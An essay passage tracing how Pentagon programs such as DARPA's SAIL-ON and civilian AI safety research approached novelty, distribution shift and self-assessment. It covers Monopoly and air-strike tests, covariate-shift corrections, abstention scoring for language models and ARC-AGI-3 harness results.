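It was much less consistent at noticing changes. It missed more than two thirds of the medium and hard rearrangements but still won about 80 percent of the games, probably because it recalculated the value of its position from the current board whether or not it had detected a change. It met the Pentagon's first demand, coping with surprise, but not the second, reporting its own limits. Coping without noticing does no harm in Monopoly, but in the air strike, a jet that avoided a longer-range missile without registering the new range would leave the next pilot unwarned.

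The grades predicted difficulty poorly. On the rearranged boards, the player won more often as the difficulty grade rose. With medium changes to attributes, it won far more often than under normal rules, probably because the change hurt the three programmed opponents more than it hurt the player.

### Opponents who follow a script

Those opponents played sound Monopoly strategies by fixed rules and did not adapt to the change or to the player, so the win rate is a generous measure. When the evaluators put two copies of the Arizona State and Tufts player into the same game with a programmed opponent, each copy won about 40 percent of the time, roughly half its usual share. Each copy was a more capable opponent for the other than the programmed players were, but it did not specifically look for the other's weak points.

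The evaluators also chose changes to cover many types rather than to defeat the player, so the 70 percent is an average over their mix. An enemy who could pick the change would always pick the hard new objects and actions, and the player would win 29 percent of the time. Its worst case could be even lower, because the library holds only the changes that the evaluators thought of.

The game was easier than a battlefield in other ways too. The change lasted for the rest of the series, so the player had dozens of games to adjust, whereas the Russians who painted their trucks in stripes later switched to swirls. The simulator also gave the player much of the game's true state, including some of the new values, such as a rent, in its description of the board, but a drone has to infer from a picture that there is a tank under the net.

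There are good reasons to start with a game whose opponents don't adapt. If they did, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the player lost because of the change or because the opponents got smarter. Games are also easy to repeat, and a few live trials could not have separated 76 percent from 70. A fair criticism is that SAIL-ON's Monopoly scores measure how well a system handles surprises that no one intends, such as snow, while the first reason DARPA gave for the program was an adversary's surprise actions.

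The air strike scenario was meant to be more realistic. Chadwick and colleagues justify it with Kosovo, where Serbian air defenses forced NATO aircraft to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to find. In their example, the launchers' range grows, and an AI system that does not detect the change keeps sending aircraft until it has lost them. But the changes are still scripted. The simulator introduces them after a set number of battles, and a launcher becomes a decoy because a researcher chose that change, regardless of what the jet has done.

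A system gets 1 point for destroying the store, half a point for breaking off and none if it loses the jet. It should therefore attack whenever it puts its chance of success above 50 percent, so the scoring treats the aircraft and the target as equally valuable. The mine-hunting vehicle, without a link, should have declared a lane clear only if it was at least 91 percent sure. Whether self-assessment looks worthwhile in a test like this depends heavily on the points awarded for giving up.

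### How much the needs shaped the goals

The solicitations don't show whether the Defense Science Board's reports led to these programs. SAIL-ON's never mentions the Board, but it has no bibliography at all, so a missing citation proves little. The long extracts from CAML's solicitation don't mention the Board either, though the full text might. The language is close. The Board wanted people to know whether a system was inside its envelope of competence, and DARPA wanted learning systems to know their abilities and "the conditions under which those abilities were learned". The Board wrote that a machine must notice a change and adapt to it, and Senator's four steps run in the same order. Still, officials in the same department, worried about the same wars, could easily have arrived at similar wording separately.

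Scientific motives are much easier to document than military ones. The SAIL-ON solicitation gives the military reason in one short paragraph and then reviews the failures of AI research. Expert systems, which worked from handwritten rules, were brittle and expensive to update. Programs that were supposed to adapt old solutions to new cases ended up only retrieving old cases. Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero had learned from enormous numbers of games in which the rules never changed. DARPA classed SAIL-ON as basic research, expected no secret work from the teams it was soliciting, and ranked scientific merit above relevance to its own mission in judging proposals. It also left the choice of test domain open, giving chess, poker, image recognition and driving as examples.

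The researchers also described SAIL-ON in civilian terms, and a civilian science agency could have run most of the program without changing its text. "There is no science of novelty," Kejriwal said in *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?*, an article from his university (Baker, 2020). His example was an online retailer during the pandemic, when customers rushed to buy toilet paper. A security program that had never handled so many orders would classify them as a cyberattack and block them. His partners at Purdue University worked on ride-sharing.

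A few requirements reflect the military need most clearly. SAIL-ON's players had to react as soon as a change appeared and could not go offline to retrain, which follows from Senator's point that the data for retraining would not exist. CAML was concerned with how many people it takes to watch the machines, which matters to commanders, though it might also matter to a taxi company. Both programs were also to end with military applications. CAML planned demonstrations on Pentagon platforms. In SAIL-ON's first phase, a separate government team was to compare possible defense applications so that DARPA could choose one. The team would then build a generator of surprises for it in the second phase and test the research teams' systems on it in the third.

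## Distribution shift in military and civilian research

Many civilian statisticians and computer scientists had worked on this problem for years, under the name distribution shift, before the SAIL-ON researchers talked about online retailers and ride-sharing. The military was not the first to worry about novelty, though the Pentagon's reports alone could give that impression. Some people and some money did move between military and AI safety research, so there is probably a little truth in the idea that AI safety researchers took the problem over from the military.

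### Work that came before the Board's

In 1955 the statistician E. S. Page published a test for detecting that a series of measurements has changed at some unknown point, which matters to anyone inspecting a factory's output. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out a correction for models whose inputs change while the meaning of each input stays the same. Researchers call this covariate shift. If x is a picture, y its correct label, p₀ the distribution of the training data and p* the distribution in use, the assumption is

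p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x)

and the correction gives each example the weight p*(x) / p₀(x).

Suppose 5 of a developer's 100 labeled pictures show snow, but half of the pictures in the field will. To estimate the error rate in the field, the developer can give each snowy picture a weight of 50/5, or 10, and each of the others a weight of 50/95, or about 0.53. If the recognizer gets two of the five snowy pictures and five of the other 95 wrong, its plain error rate is 7 percent and its weighted error rate is about 23 percent. The weighted rate is the better forecast, but five pictures carry half the weight, and one more mistake among them would raise it to about 33 percent. If the developer has no snowy pictures, weighting can't estimate how the recognizer will do on snow, so the method handles a change in the mix of known conditions but not novelty in the Pentagon's sense.

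By 2009 researchers had written enough on the subject to fill a book, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had titled his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) "Artificial Intelligence in the Open World". The Defense Science Board's study followed in 2012.

In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Thomas Dietterich (2017), a computer scientist at Oregon State University, describes a program that his group trained to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups, because the mix of insects shows how healthy a stream is. The program did well in tests, but real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other bugs, and it had to put each of these into one of its 54 groups. When the researchers made it reject pictures on which its confidence was low, it rejected more than a fifth of the known insects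 and accepted more than a fifth of the foreign objects. Dietterich's later talk, *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), dates that estimate to 2011.

In the early 1990s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used a neural network to steer a van called Navlab, part of a project that had begun in the 1980s with DARPA money. The network also reconstructed the camera image. A poor reconstruction suggested that the road was unlike the training roads and that the steering angle was unreliable. The Pentagon had therefore helped pay for a machine that checked its own inputs about 20 years before the Board asked for one.

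### 2016

Dietterich gave the AAAI presidential address in early 2016 and published it the following year. He separated known unknowns, the uncertainties a system can reason about, from unknown unknowns, the things its model leaves out. He pointed out that nobody can list every condition for a car engine to start, because the list would have to include the absence of a potato in the tailpipe. A complete model would also be a bad idea, since error grows with a model's complexity and shrinks with the amount of training data. Donald Rumsfeld had made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous as defense secretary in 2002, but the shared phrase is poor evidence that Dietterich got the problem from the Pentagon.

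That June, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which became a standard reference for civilian safety research. One of its five problems is robustness to distributional change. When a model is trained on one distribution and used on another, they wanted to ensure that it often performs well and that "it knows when it is performing badly". Ideally, it would then act conservatively or ask a person. Their example was a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings, which does very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes.

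These are almost exactly the Pentagon's two demands. But the Board's second study is also dated June 2016, so it and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are unlikely to have drawn on each other. The Board's first study had been out for four years, and the paper's 170 references include neither that study nor any DARPA report. They do include Shimodaira's paper, the 2009 book, and a 2011 paper on learners that may answer "I don't know" but must be accurate whenever they do answer.

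### People and money

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, helped fund both civilian works. It awarded Dietterich $200,000 for a project called *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, and the same grant program supported Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors.

Dietterich also had military connections. His address cites Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, on the danger of copying one flaw across a whole robot force. Unlike the Pentagon, Dietterich thought a treaty banning autonomous weapons would be safer. In 2013 he and Ted Senator, who later managed SAIL-ON, co-wrote with many others a DARPA-funded paper on detecting insider threats from unusual computer use at a company. The paper is probably the best evidence that military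 research was a forerunner of the civilian work, because it shows that DARPA was funding anomaly detection at Oregon State before the address. But the anomalies were in employees' behavior, and the research did not address whether a machine could recognize its own limits.

There is clear evidence that Pentagon money and ideas reached university researchers from 2019 on. DARPA allocated $1.2 million to Kejriwal's group and its partners at Purdue, according to Baker. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, sorts its surprises by the hierarchy that SAIL-ON's working group developed. *NovelGym* (2024), a set of simulated environments, cites the Navy-led paper on the air strike.

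The civilian safety agendas came from other people. Dietterich (2021), in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, names Dan Hendrycks among his student collaborators. In 2019 the two published a benchmark that adds snow, fog, blur and other corruptions to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. In 2021 Hendrycks wrote a research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, with two of Amodei's co-authors and one other colleague. Also in 2021, a group led from Stanford released WILDS, a collection of data sets with real-world distribution shifts. One of them tests models on tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data.

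Military and civilian research on distribution shift are similar mostly because researchers in each field developed the same ideas independently. In both settings, a trained classifier used outside the laboratory encounters objects it never saw in training and classifies them confidently. DARPA's influence is clearest in the research on novelty in games and simulations after 2019, and is hard to find in the safety agendas.

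### An enemy or the weather

The Board wrote for a commander facing an enemy, while most civilian work involves neither, and this affects the mathematical assumptions. Covariate shift assumes that a given picture keeps its meaning when conditions change. That is roughly true of snow, since a tank in the snow is still a tank, but an opponent can break the assumption with decoys. In the launcher example, the share of flags that were correct fell from nine in ten to one in seven. Amodei and colleagues call the assumption very strong and point out that nobody can test it without labels from the new conditions.

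Civilian researchers do study adversaries, but they often limit what those adversaries can do. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to do as well as it can on the worst distribution in a chosen set. This is close to the worst-case error W from the striped trucks, except that the researcher chooses the conditions, while Russian truck crews choose their own paint. Dietterich's address likewise describes an adversary that can disturb the data only up to a fixed limit, mainly as a way to make a system cautious. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is about accidents and lists malicious attackers among related problems that others study.

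Civilian researchers also have to plan for more users than any commander does. Suppose a model answers 100 million questions a day and flags 1 percent of them as doubtful. If a reviewer can check 200 a day, the company needs 5,000 reviewers. Referring every doubtful question to a person becomes impractical, so researchers have to decide what the system should do by default. Amodei and colleagues also noted that asking a person may be impossible when time is short. A drone that has lost its link cannot ask either.

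The military research lacked measurements. The Board named the envelope of competence but did not quantify its limits. Chadwick and colleagues concede that military records are often too few or too unreliable to train on, so they rely on simulators. Civilian researchers had public data that anyone could use to check a claim, and the results were sobering.

In a 2024 talk, Dietterich reported tests of novelty detectors on a collection of small photographs with 80 known classes and 20 new ones. Each detector was rated by the chance that it judges a random new picture stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gets 50 percent. Two methods that measure distance from the training pictures got 51 and 44 percent. The best simple method, which treats a low value for the classifier's highest raw score as a sign of novelty, got 72 percent. The usual conversion of raw scores to percentages loses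 that information.

Dietterich's explanation is that the networks respond to missing familiar features and hardly at all to strange ones. An elephant looks novel to a network that never trained on elephants because few of the network's features respond to the animal's head, not because of its trunk and tusks. A network trained on elephants would classify an elephant with wings as an ordinary elephant because its elephant classifier ignores wings. If the same holds for vehicle recognizers, netting over a known tank would raise a false alarm, while a truck with a rocket launcher bolted to its bed might pass as an ordinary truck. He expects large models trained on very broad data to represent new objects much better, but warns that what they have learned may be unreliable.

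### Models that decline to answer

Civilian research on chatbots has recently returned to the second demand by looking at how tests are scored. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that language models guess partly because tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, a model with a 25 percent chance of being right averages a quarter of a point by guessing and gets zero by saying it doesn't know. They proposed telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, so that answering raises its expected score only when its confidence is above t. At a threshold of 75 percent, the deduction is three points. The same rule applied to the mine-hunting vehicle without a link, where a loss ten times the gain gives a threshold of 91 percent.

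A model that declines more questions can still get many of its answers wrong. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model declined 1 percent, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. The newer model gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers and almost as many correct ones, but 54 percent of the answers it did give were wrong. Using AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, researchers at Meta found that training models to reason at length often made them worse at declining questions that have no answer.

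Agents have the same difficulty with tasks. The models Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely rank their working fixes above their failed ones. An agent that cannot rank its attempts this way will decline the wrong ones.

### The 2019 premise and ARC-AGI-3

DARPA wrote in its SAIL-ON announcement that machines facing the unexpected "continue to apply outmoded techniques until they are retrained". That was a fair description in 2019, but it doesn't fit the best systems of 2026 well.

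ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games. When the set was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under comparable conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

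The different number that many people saw, 99.9 percent, comes from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

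| Reasoning effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than it did in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent there. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely shared comparison of 99.9 with 7.8 percent mixes the two harnesses, and notes that TNW had printed it too. In the Standard harness, the rise between the two OpenAI models is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still very large for so short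 a time. For a military buyer, the table shows that a score applies to the model together with its memory software, so a contractor who replaced that software would need to test again.

Astra's notes show something close to what Senator had asked for. It recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand it invented as it went. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote one program to model the moving patrols in a guarded maze and another to check its predictions against what it then saw. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels.

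### Puzzles without an opponent

An ARC-AGI-3 player knows from the first move that the rules are unfamiliar, and it has no old habits to drop. The games therefore test whether it can learn new rules, but hardly test whether it notices that familiar ones have changed. The snow, the netting and the longer-range missile are all changes to familiar conditions. In the StressWeb experiment, also from 2026, models that knew how websites work passed about half as many checkpoints when some buttons began to need a double click.

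The ARC-AGI-3 games also contain no deception. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic, so if a button moves a block once, it will do so again, and one experiment can be enough to learn what the button does. On a battlefield, an opponent may stage some of the evidence. If one observation in five is false at random, a player who trusts a single observation is wrong 20 percent of the time, and one who goes by the majority of three is wrong about 10 percent of the time. But an opponent who chooses which observations to fake can make all three agree on a false answer. The ability to draw conclusions from very few moves, which ARC-AGI-3 rewards, could then become a weakness.

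Astra's 62.7 percent score would not carry over to a drone without a communications link. Astra is a large model that runs in a data center, and the test run cost about $26,000.

The games are an even poorer test of the Pentagon's second demand, that a system report its own limits. Every game has a solution, so "I can't do this" is never the right answer, and a player loses nothing by always continuing. A mine-hunting vehicle that behaved the same way would declare every lane clear, even those it could not search reliably.
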